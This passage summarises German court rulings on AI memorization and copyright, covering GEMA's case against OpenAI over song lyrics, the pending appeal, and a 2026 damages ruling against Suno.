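A German court has put more weight on how simple the prompts were. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) recounts OpenAI's argument that its models do not store particular texts but reflect patterns learned from all their training data. On 11 November 2025 the court ruled largely for GEMA. According to the headnotes in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorization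 by comparing the original work with the answer to a simple prompt, and a memorized text inside a model is itself a copy under German law. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that the court also rejected the idea that simple prompts make the user responsible for the output.

On this reasoning, a claimant doesn't need to show that copying is frequent. One close match from a simple prompt may be enough if the text is too long and distinctive for the model to have produced it by chance.

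OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and MME (2026) notes that the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. In May 2026, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The lower court applied similar reasoning to music in July 2026. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that the court ordered Suno, whose model generates songs, to pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that the court held that the model contained copies of the songs because people could extract the originals from it. The court compared this to how an MP3 file stores music imperfectly.
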